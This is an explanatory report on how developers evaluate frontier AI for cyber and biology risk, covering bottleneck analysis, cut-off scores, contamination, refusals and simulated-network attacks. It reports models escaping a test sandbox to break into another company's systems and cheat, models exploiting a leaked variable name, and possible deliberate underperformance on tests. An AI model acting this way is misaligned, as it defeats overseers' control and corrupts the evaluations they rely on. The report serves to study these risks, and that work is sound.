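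Together, these two figures give the attacker's saving. On the averages in the table, if AI automated half of weaponisation, the whole attack would become 18% cheaper. Even if AI made weaponisation free, 64% of the cost would remain, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks. Making reconnaissance free as well would raise that to about 2.2 times. These increases are substantial, but much smaller than those that can occur when a step goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

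Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's 50-challenge set, which put it above the company's alert threshold. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. But each of these challenges tests a single bottleneck. Google had expected them to become too easy for models, so it had commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks and cover all seven chains. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

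Google gave models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if one attempt succeeded, so strict scoring doesn't explain the contrast. Cybersecurity experts decided what the results meant for the critical level, without using a fixed threshold for cost savings.

Google has assessed later models similarly. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's document by the tracker ConductAtlas, reports that the 2026 model also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again set out cyber threat models alongside its assessment of the critical level.

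### When cheaper steps lead to more attacks

A fall in cost does not by itself mean more attacks. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* asks why criminals who carry out, say, 1,000 attacks of some kind each week don't carry out 2,000. One possible reason is that a step gets much harder the more often attackers do it, for instance because they run out of easy victims. The institute calls such a step rate-limiting. Another possible reason is that more attacks would provoke a reaction, such as prosecution or better defences.

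The institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if it helps with every rate-limiting step, there is no important counter-reaction, and defenders do not benefit as much. It presents these conditions as sufficient, but its reasoning implies that the first is also nearly necessary. Suppose a gang can send 1,000 tailored emails a week, exploit 50 of the resulting break-ins and launder the proceeds of 10. If AI lets the gang send ten times as many emails, it can still launder the proceeds of only 10 break-ins a week.

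Looking for the step that holds attackers back is stricter than looking for costly phases, and it can lead to different conclusions about two versions of the same attack. In a simple denial-of-service attack, criminals use hijacked machines to flood a network with traffic. The institute expects little growth in these attacks, because AI does not increase the number of easily hijacked machines or of profitable, unprotected targets. A subtler version imitates a website's real users, and the attacker must tailor it to each site. AI can do much of that tailoring, so the institute expects these attacks to increase.

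Counter-reactions are harder to forecast. In the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, a security expert describes ransomware gangs rushing to use a cheap new exploit, running out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks, and then going quiet until the next exploit appears. Attackers may also hold back a zero-day because using it could alert defenders to the flaw. These constraints work best against people who expect to attack repeatedly, and offer less protection against a single catastrophic attack because most of the reaction would come after the damage.

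The condition about defenders can hold for some targets and fail for others. A tool that finds software flaws helps developers who use it before releasing a program, but it helps attackers when users are slow to install the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that organisations with weak security are especially exposed. They have invested little in security because they assumed attackers had little reason to target them, and cheaper attacks undermine that assumption. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects advances in AI to favour attackers in the near term, so evaluators cannot assume defenders will keep pace.

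The Golden Gate Institute for AI says DeepMind's study has far more detail and better data than its own. But it objects that the study leaves out the balance between attack and defence, as well as "softer" work such as money laundering. This is a fair objection, because the study's seven phases end with the theft or the damage, and a criminal still has to get paid after that. The institute's alternative, however, relies heavily on judgement. Its overview, *AI and Cybersecurity*, calls the report an early, partial draft, and the institute has published analyses of only two of the five kinds of attack it planned to cover.

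### Naming the attacker and the outcome

Whether a step is a bottleneck also depends on who is attacking. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. A state or a criminal group starts with some rungs already in place, such as money, expertise or equipment, and AI can add some of the missing ones. An evaluation, it argues, should name:

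- the harmful outcome, and the threshold for it;
- the actor, and what that actor already has;
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens;
- how this changes the speed, scale, reliability or secrecy of the attack, or the expertise it takes;
- the human help and physical limits that remain;
- whether defenders could use the same capability.

DeepMind's survey identifies the bottleneck but doesn't fully account for differences between attackers. Writing a working exploit might take a Google security expert a few weeks, while a novice might never manage it. The survey would therefore record a moderate cost for a step that most people could not complete at all. A model that removed this barrier would save the expert a few weeks, but it would let the novice do something they could not do before.

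### The dispute over bottlenecks in biology

In biology, there is no agreement on which step holds attackers back. It could be knowledge of what to do, the hands-on skill to do it, or access to materials and equipment. The answer determines which tests matter, because a written test measures knowledge fairly well, skill only indirectly and access to materials not at all.

The argument that lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back starts from how much knowledge models can now supply. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol that people with only the internet had. If lack of expertise is what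 stops a novice, a model that answers like a specialist removes much of the obstacle. The troubleshooting results matter most to this argument, because much of an expert's unwritten knowledge lies in recognising what has gone wrong.

Those who think a lack of hands-on skill holds attackers back reply that people learn laboratory technique through practice, and that a correct protocol is little use to someone who cannot carry it out. Outside testers told Google that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users, but that it gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. A laboratory trial with 153 participants also found that AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. Google calls the gap between test results and real-world risk an open question, especially where this kind of tacit knowledge matters.

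The argument for materials is that a model, however good its advice, cannot supply biological materials or do physical experiments by itself. CSIS points to research from 2026 in which AI designed thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. The researchers synthesised and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked, but they needed expert staff, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. If materials are the limit, controls on who can obtain them, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, should remain effective as models improve. This argument does not apply to people who already have what they need, and CSIS accepts that AI may strengthen a well-resourced laboratory or a capable insider.

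Specifying the attacker settles part of this dispute, because a trained insider and a novice lack different things. The novice is the hard case, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for known weapons are mainly about novices. The evidence leans towards hands-on skill as the main obstacle for them, since models clearly helped non-experts write protocols but did not detectably help people finish laboratory work. This evidence is not strong, because the trial used models that are now well over a year old and better troubleshooting could make up for some lack of practice. For now, a high score on a written biology test is a reason to investigate further, but it cannot show that a novice would succeed.

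### How bottleneck analysis goes wrong

An analysis can miss an attack route. DeepMind's seven chains come from past breaches and from misuse that Google could observe, so they may leave out methods that attackers have kept hidden or not yet tried. The 12,000 cases also show the steps where attackers turn to AI for help, which may not be the steps that hold them back.

The error becomes apparent when someone succeeds in a way that nobody listed. This happened on a small scale in Google's tests, where Gemini 3 Pro solved 2 of the 11 hard challenges through shortcuts their designers had not intended. Google's experts thought the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, so they counted both. In a real attack, an unforeseen shortcut might bypass the step that evaluators were relying on to stop the attacker. Another warning sign is a model that completes whole attacks much more often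 than its results on the separate steps predict, as in the sevenfold gap that Anterola and colleagues left unexplained.

A bottleneck can also move. If AI made weaponisation free, reconnaissance would rise from 19% of the average cost to 30% of what remained, and a test of weaponisation would no longer measure the main obstacle. When this happens, a model usually scores almost perfectly on the old bottleneck but still fails at whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro fits this pattern, with 11 out of 12 on the earlier challenges and 0 out of 13 on the new ones. The difficulty may have moved from completing single steps to combining them, although Google had also made the new challenges harder and more realistic in other ways. Evaluators can guard against testing an outdated bottleneck by repeating the analysis after each large gain in capability, and Rodriguez and colleagues said that they would keep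 updating theirs.

Attackers can sometimes buy a step or skip it. A gang that cannot break into a company may be able to pay someone who already has access. If that access sells for far less than the estimated cost of breaking in, the estimate overstates the obstacle, and a model's skill at breaking in will make less difference than the estimate suggests.

It is easier to overlook that some attackers can skip a step entirely. The Golden Gate Institute for AI lists moving from one computer to another inside a network as a bottleneck in targeted phishing, but a fraudster who persuades someone to transfer money never needs to do it. Evaluators who were reassured by a model's failure at that step would miss its usefulness for fraud. With state attackers, evaluators could instead overestimate how much a model would help. One of the institute's experts said these attackers are generally limited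 by their intelligence about targets, not their technical ability, so a model with excellent technical scores might add little to what they can already do.

Past incidents may also be a poor guide to new kinds of attack. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking part in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, they exploited an unknown flaw, gained higher privileges, moved across systems and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Each of these steps would fit somewhere in the standard phases. But DeepMind's survey measured the effort of an attack in days of human work, and the Golden Gate Institute counts the fear of prosecution among the things that hold attackers back. Neither applies in the same way to a model that attacks without being told to, in order to get a better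 score.

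## Setting a cut-off score on a test

Once evaluators know which step holds attackers back, they must decide what score on a test of that step counts as a warning. This cut-off score is an indicative threshold. A model that exceeds it may have reached a capability threshold, but the score alone does not prove it. Some developers name tests without committing to a cut-off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework 10% on this criterion because the framework listed public biology and hacking benchmarks but no scores that would trigger safeguards.

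OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the Astra model on 3 September, gives cut-offs for ten biology tests. OpenAI set them in three ways: by measuring how well human experts perform, by requiring a margin of improvement over an existing tool, and by surveying experts.

### Measuring human experts

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices who want to create known threats. OpenAI suspects that one of these novices' main obstacles is learning laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and the unwritten knowledge that comes with practice. Four tests measure what a model knows about these skills, and each cut-off comes from experts' answers to the same questions.

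| Test | Basis of the cut-off | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
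| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

About four-fifths of the experts score at or below the 80th percentile. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each, describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. Twelve independent experts answered the questions to provide the baseline. Astra scored 12 percentage points above the resulting cut-off.

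Twelve people is a small sample for setting a cut-off. Even if OpenAI had drawn them at random from all suitable experts, there would be a 7% chance (0.8 to the power 12) that none of them belonged to the top fifth, and the cut-off would then probably be too low. A few unusually strong experts could also make it too high.

The virology questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built the test with the Center for AI Safety. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop it. Each of the 322 questions presents a practical laboratory problem, often with an image. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. Their 78th-percentile score was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as an estimate of the 80th percentile.

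These scores are low partly because the test gives no partial credit. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. If a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly 78% of the time, they will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, which is the experts' average. Judging each statement correctly 91% of the time raises that to about 57%, close to Astra's score, so a fairly modest gain in accuracy on each statement can more than double the score.

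AI models have already overtaken the experts. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on the text-only VCT questions more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* took the VCT results to suggest that AI had surpassed experts in practical virology knowledge.

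That conclusion is about knowledge of a limited field. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that its designers judged too hazardous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of another model, likewise says that VCT measures risk-relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

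An expert baseline is also an indirect way to judge how much a model would help a novice. Scores may overstate that help, because a specialist wrote each question and clearly described what someone did and what went wrong. A novice might not notice the problem, might describe it badly, or might be unable to follow the advice. But a model that only matches the average expert might already help a novice a great deal, in which case the 80th percentile is too high. On the virology test, using the experts' average would have lowered the cut-off from 31% to 22%.

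### Requiring a margin over an existing tool

A second way to set a cut-off is to compare the model with something people can already use. For the DNA Sequence Design for Transcription Factor Binding test, OpenAI used Ledidi, a freely available design program, and set the cut-off at a 90% win rate over it across 550 tasks. OpenAI reasoned that beating such a simple and widely available tool some of the time would mean little, and that only a high win rate was likely to indicate a new kind of ability. Astra won 62 of the 550 comparisons (11.27%), and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, won 13.7%.

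This method builds the baseline into the score, so it suits thresholds that count only additional help. But a win rate does not measure how much a model helps people use the existing tool. A model that designs worse sequences than Ledidi might still help someone install Ledidi, run it and interpret the results. The baseline also goes out of date whenever someone releases a better free tool.

OpenAI based the 90% figure on its own specialists' judgement and a survey of 20 independent experts, not on the comparison itself, so the size of the margin still depended on opinion.

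### Surveying experts

The tests for OpenAI's Critical threshold rely more on expert opinion. This threshold covers models that help experts create new threats and models that can complete the whole process alone. OpenAI also ran these tests on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra | Helpful-only model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
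|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 |
| SHP2 Protein Function Prediction | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Phage–plasmid Co-evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

All four tests measure how well a model predicts the results of biological experiments, but their scales differ. The first score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts every result in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. The second is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain, and the third is a composite. The fourth is a penalty for giving a low probability to an outcome that occurred. None of Astra's scores crossed the cut-off for its test, and OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached Critical in biology.

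OpenAI says that setting a cut-off for the last three tests "is difficult". It chose the 0.60 cut-off for SHP2 and the 0.75 cut-off after several rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the 9.40 cut-off, it also considered how well someone could predict the outcome using only the changes that recurred in other runs of the experiment. It based the 0.600 cut-off for the AAV test on guidance from internal and external experts. OpenAI calls all four cut-offs preliminary and expects to revise its methods and thresholds.

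A survey of this kind is weaker evidence than a human baseline. The virologists' 22.1% is a measurement that someone could repeat with more people. The experts who helped choose 0.60 were estimating what a dangerous model would score, and nobody can check their estimate because no model is yet known to be dangerous in this way.

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to check how far a cut-off would have to move to change the result. On the AAV test, a simple baseline using an older protein model scores 0.288, and Astra's score is about three-quarters of the way from there to the cut-off. If the experts had chosen 0.50, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed it. The SHP2 cut-off would have to fall by a third before Astra reached it, and the coronavirus cut-off by 44%. OpenAI's conclusion therefore only needs the cut-offs for those two tests to be roughly right.

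### What a failed test can rule out

Developers use failed tests to make what is known as an inability argument. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it, this is the claim that a system's risk is acceptable because the system lacks the ability to do serious harm, even when it tries. The UK's AI Security Institute and GovAI worked out a detailed version for cyberattacks, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, present as a chain of claims:

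1. The developer identifies the easiest ways in which a model could enable serious harm, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which are tasks it can test safely and which predict performance on the real thing. Here these are two sets of hacking challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
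3. It sets cut-offs that correspond to what different kinds of attacker can do. Ideally, non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices first attempt the same tasks with only internet search, so that evaluators know which scores separate the two groups.
4. It shows that the model, properly tested, does not raise a non-expert's performance to the level of an apprentice.

A score below the cut-off shows that a model cannot enable the harm only if any model that could enable it would score above the cut-off. A test that meets this condition is a rule-out test. Scoring above the cut-off does not show that a model is dangerous, because the harm may also require skills that the test does not measure.

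In practice, a test result only makes it more or less likely that a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability. Suppose also that a model with the capability would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 40% of the time. The chance that the model has the capability drops to about 2% if it fails the test, but rises only to about 37% if it passes.

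A test can also be so hard that failing it is no evidence that a model is safe. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), David Duvenaud, who worked on evaluations at Anthropic, gives the example of a model that guesses someone's password just by looking at them. He points out that this would be very alarming, but that someone who can't do it may still be dangerous. A test meant to rule out a harm therefore has to be easier than causing that harm.

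OpenAI uses this reasoning for the SHP2 test. The model receives measurements for about half of the protein variants and predicts the rest. This is a narrower problem than designing something new, so OpenAI believes a low score may indicate limited Critical capabilities. Anthropic took a similar view of a sequence design test on which Claude Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic regarded the result as an early sign of an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for reaching its threshold for new weapons.

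Passing the biology tests proves little about harm because the tests cover only part of an attack. Anterola and colleagues found that most tests measure planning and laboratory knowledge, while the later stages, where the consequences could be greatest, lack agreed tests for AI. They found no test specific to delivery. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution, and says trials of people doing laboratory work could eventually change this.

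Setting the cut-off too high is the more dangerous mistake on a rule-out test, because a capable model can then fail the test and be wrongly considered safe. A cut-off that is too low leads to unnecessary safeguards for a harmless model. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend conservative cut-offs, low enough to allow for the model doing somewhat better in the real world than in the test. They also warn that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to choose tasks on which the model performs poorly. Their main remedy is to have outsiders check the choice of tasks and cut-offs.

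### Combining separate skills

An attack usually requires several skills, so evaluators also have to decide what a mixture of high and low scores means. Duvenaud describes how his team at Anthropic tried to set the combined levels of hacking, planning and social engineering (manipulating people) ability beyond which they would worry. He said combining these "just became really a big mess", and the team felt unable to defend the resulting arguments. They gave up after months of revisions.

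Setting cut-offs is hard when an attack requires several skills, because the cut-off for one skill has to depend on the scores for the others. Suppose an attack requires three skills and evaluators start to worry when its overall chance of success reaches 30%. A model that is equally good at all three reaches that point at about 67% on each. A model that succeeds 95%, 95% and 35% of the time has a 32% chance of completing the attack, but a rule that required 67% on every skill would miss it. A rule that flagged any model scoring above 67% on at least one skill would include it, but would also flag a model with 95%, 5% and 5%, which would complete the attack only about 0.2% of the time. Without a good model of the attack, it is difficult to work out how each cut-off should depend on the other scores.

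Duvenaud's team then tested whether a model could sabotage its users' work or hide its abilities. They gathered statistics on single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands that might occur in a year of use, and worked backwards to a cut-off. Duvenaud considered this an improvement but said it was still unclear how to get from the results to a claim that a year's deployment would be safe. The method also seems better suited to sabotage by the model, which could occur in any interaction, than to weapons, where the danger comes from a few determined people.

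OpenAI does not use a formula to combine its biology tests. It observed that Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs for High, if refusals count as correct, and treated the model as High. Astra fell short on the fourth test, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, where it scored well below the 80th percentile of experts whether or not refusals count as correct. A developer that required a model to exceed every cut-off would not have treated Astra as High.

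### Saturation and retired tests

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. A set of long-form questions about biological threats, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, is already saturated, and Anterola and colleagues excluded it from their main indicators. OpenAI believes the Tacit Knowledge test could be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be getting close, and it is considering retiring both. If it retired them, the evidence for High would consist of one test above its cut-off and one below.

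A cut-off can stop being useful well before its test is saturated. Anterola and colleagues compiled VCT scores of about 30% for GPT-4o (August 2024), 35% for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), 41% for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 52% for GPT-5.5 (April 2026). They consider the test unsaturated because scores can still rise well above 52%. But most of these models had already passed the 31% cut-off, so another pass gives evaluators no new evidence about whether a model belongs in the High category, although the test can still show which of two models knows more virology.

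Retiring a test also interrupts the record of progress, because scores on its replacement are not comparable with the old ones. And the replacement needs its own cut-off, which may be less certain than the old one, as when OpenAI replaced two older Critical tests with three new ones that had only preliminary cut-offs. Perhaps for this reason, developers sometimes keep a doubtful test for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists TroubleshootingBench among the evaluations for another model, eight weeks after the Astra card raised the possibility of retiring it.

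Newer tests are meant to measure skills that existing ones do not cover. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of them, Bio-Probe, which measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 results from seven academics. Because the results are unpublished, the test is protected from contamination, but with so few of them, chance can affect scores a lot. OpenAI calls the test exploratory. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model tested, kept the High rating for biology. That is compatible with SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change.

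### Contamination, leaks and faulty grading

Contamination, a model's exposure in training to a test's tasks or answers, can make the model look more capable than it is. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI built a version of the test containing only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

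OpenAI's biology tests use mainly unpublished material. The new Critical tests use experimental results that collaborators had not released, and the SHP2 test excludes well-studied variants from its scored portion. TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that are not available online, while ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses published ones. If memorised procedures explained Astra's results, one would expect it to do better on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, but it missed the cut-off on the former and passed it on the latter.

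A model can also learn something about the answer from the test environment. In the Hard-negative Protein Binding Prediction test, the model received five candidate proteins and had to identify which ones would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. A variable name in the test software contained the phrase "single_true", and some interim versions of the model worked out from it how many answers were correct. A model that knows only one of the five is correct can pick it by chance 20% of the time, and the test's cut-off is 30%.

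Astra scored 0.0% on this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra's score is also odd, because a model that picked one protein at random each time would score about 20%. Astra may have been naming several proteins, or none, in which case the zero would reflect how it answered more than what it knew about biology. OpenAI found the variable name by reading transcripts of the model's work, which is also the best way to investigate a suspicious score. The leak contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

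The Ledidi comparison had a different problem. Its scores were based on estimates of how well the DNA sequences bound, which came from a family of prediction models called BPNet. No one made the sequences and measured their binding. A model that improved its score might have become better at biology, or might only have learned to exploit BPNet's mistakes. OpenAI expected the two to become harder to tell apart as models improved, and retired the test in favour of ones that use laboratory measurements.

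### Refusals and weak elicitation

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may decline to answer a test question that it could have answered correctly. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on the Tacit Knowledge test correctly, or 63.33%. OpenAI also counts refusals and incomplete safe answers as correct, which raises the total to 54, or 90%. Excluding those 16 responses gives 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Astra therefore falls below the 80% cut-off only if refusals and incomplete safe answers are counted as wrong.

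Counting refusals as correct is cautious because it gives an upper limit on what the model knows, but it also raises a model's score when the model refuses more often. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and it attributes some very large jumps in reported scores mostly to safety training that increased refusals. SecureBio leaves refusals out, and its score for Astra on VCT was 57.8%, between OpenAI's raw score of 55.78% and its adjusted score of 63.11%. Readers who compare scores from different organisations need to know how each one treated refusals.

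Refusals can change even when the underlying model does not. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with OpenAI's separate safety filters off, rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes earlier tests for which OpenAI also disabled its filters, so that the testers could examine the model's abilities more closely. In a helpful-only model, the model's own refusals are removed as well. Such a model scored sometimes slightly above Astra and sometimes slightly below it on OpenAI's Critical tests, so refusals probably do not explain why Astra stayed below those cut-offs.

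Even a fully cooperative model can underperform if evaluators give it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. The 30-turn limit in Google DeepMind's early cyber study could hold a model back. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities that its tests missed.

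Weak elicitation is most harmful in tests meant to rule out a capability. In the earlier example, a model with the dangerous capability passed 95% of the time, so a failure left only a 2% chance that the model had it. If poor elicitation cuts that pass rate to 60%, a failure leaves a 14% chance. The score is the same in both cases, so evaluators have to judge the quality of the elicitation separately.

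The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be sufficient when the concern is an unsophisticated attacker, who would also fail to draw out the model's full capability. For sophisticated attackers, they want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain and the model no longer fails for trivial reasons. They also want independent reviewers to read the records of individual runs. Even this may not be enough against a state, which could train the model on private data that the evaluators do not have. Models may also deliberately underperform on tests, and a failure would then be just as misleading.

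## Testing a whole cyberattack in a simulated network

Evaluators can have a model attempt the whole attack instead of working out how separate skills combine. In cybersecurity, they do this in a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone.

### Why evaluators moved beyond single puzzles

Earlier cyber tests mostly used capture-the-flag challenges like those in Google DeepMind's study. Evaluators are running out of challenges that the best models fail. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 the model was solving the institute's six longest challenges on every attempt. AISI estimates that each would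 take a human expert eight hours or more.

These challenges also leave out the work of linking steps. An attacker inside a company network has to choose what to do next, keep track of what earlier steps turned up and recover from mistakes. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but missing this weakness would lead evaluators to overestimate it. The weakness has since shrunk, and Irregular writes in *Introducing SOLVE+* that models can now chain tasks into full operations.

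Two open-weight models did worse in a whole simulated attack than their scores on single tasks would have led one to expect. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and V4-Pro fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading cyber models even when it was released. AISI treats the comparison on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than single tasks.

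### The Last Ones

Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on The Last Ones and a second range called Cooling Tower. The Last Ones has a network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack begins after the intruder has gained a foothold and ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Folkerts and colleagues measured progress as the average number of the 32 steps a model completed across several runs. They also varied the computing budget, the total number of tokens a model could use in one run. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Progress was roughly log-linear, meaning each doubling of the budget added a similar amount, and it had not levelled off at 100 million. Anterola and colleagues describe the improvement as growth in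 the success rate, but none of the seven models finished the attack, so the gain must have been in steps completed.

An attacker can easily buy more computing. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model's failure within the token budget is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker with a few hundred dollars could achieve. Anterola and colleagues want any threshold based on the range to specify the budget in advance, since a developer could otherwise keep a model below the threshold by allowing it fewer tokens.

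The following table combines figures from AISI and from Anterola and colleagues. All runs had a budget of 100 million tokens except GPT-4o's, which had 10 million.

| Model | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Attacks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
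| GPT-5.5, first result | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |

AISI later reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues pair those 6 completions with an average of 22 steps, but that average comes from the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack 3 times.

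The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed there, but AISI warned against reading this as weakness at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. Since an updated version of the same model partly succeeded only a few weeks later, a range result applies only to the version tested, not to other versions sold under the same name.

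### Average progress and finished attacks

The averages climbed steadily from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, but no model finished The Last Ones until April 2026. Much of this difference follows from arithmetic if we assume that a model has the same chance of passing each of the 32 steps and that a run ends at the first failure.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Attacks finished |
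|---|---|---|
| 92.3% | 11 | 8% |
| 95.3% | 16 | 22% |
| 97.6% | 22 | 46% |

From each row to the next, the average rises by five or six steps, but the completion rate rises by 14 percentage points the first time and 24 the second. The real models' completion rates were lower than these in every case. This could be because a few of the later steps are much harder than the rest, but with so few runs it could also be luck.

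The average can also mislead because it mixes finished and unfinished runs. Ten runs of the first Mythos Preview version averaged 22 steps, and three of them completed all 32. The other seven must therefore have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16, so most of the apparent six-step gain came from the three finished runs. GPT-5.5 finished fewer runs, but its eight unfinished runs averaged 19 or 20 steps, more than Mythos Preview's unfinished runs.

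Completion rates are more closely related to harm, and Anterola and colleagues use them in their harm estimates, but these rates are hard to measure with ten runs. A model that completes one attack in four on average still has a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, a bound that would take 59 straight failures to establish with 95% confidence.

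Their proposed threshold has the same problem. It would trigger safeguards only when the lower end of the exact confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from triggering them. But a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. With one completion in ten runs, it is about 0.3%. If the lower end had to be above 5%, triggering safeguards would take three completions in ten runs.

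Average steps are more useful as an early warning. When the average rose from 11 to 16, evaluators could see that models were getting closer to finishing the attack, even though every run still failed. They could not see from the average why the runs failed. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI notes that a stall may mean a model lacks the cyber skill for that step or cannot sustain a long plan. The cause matters for forecasting because a general improvement in planning could get a model past many obstacles at once. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber skills increasingly come as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming.

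### Zero Energy

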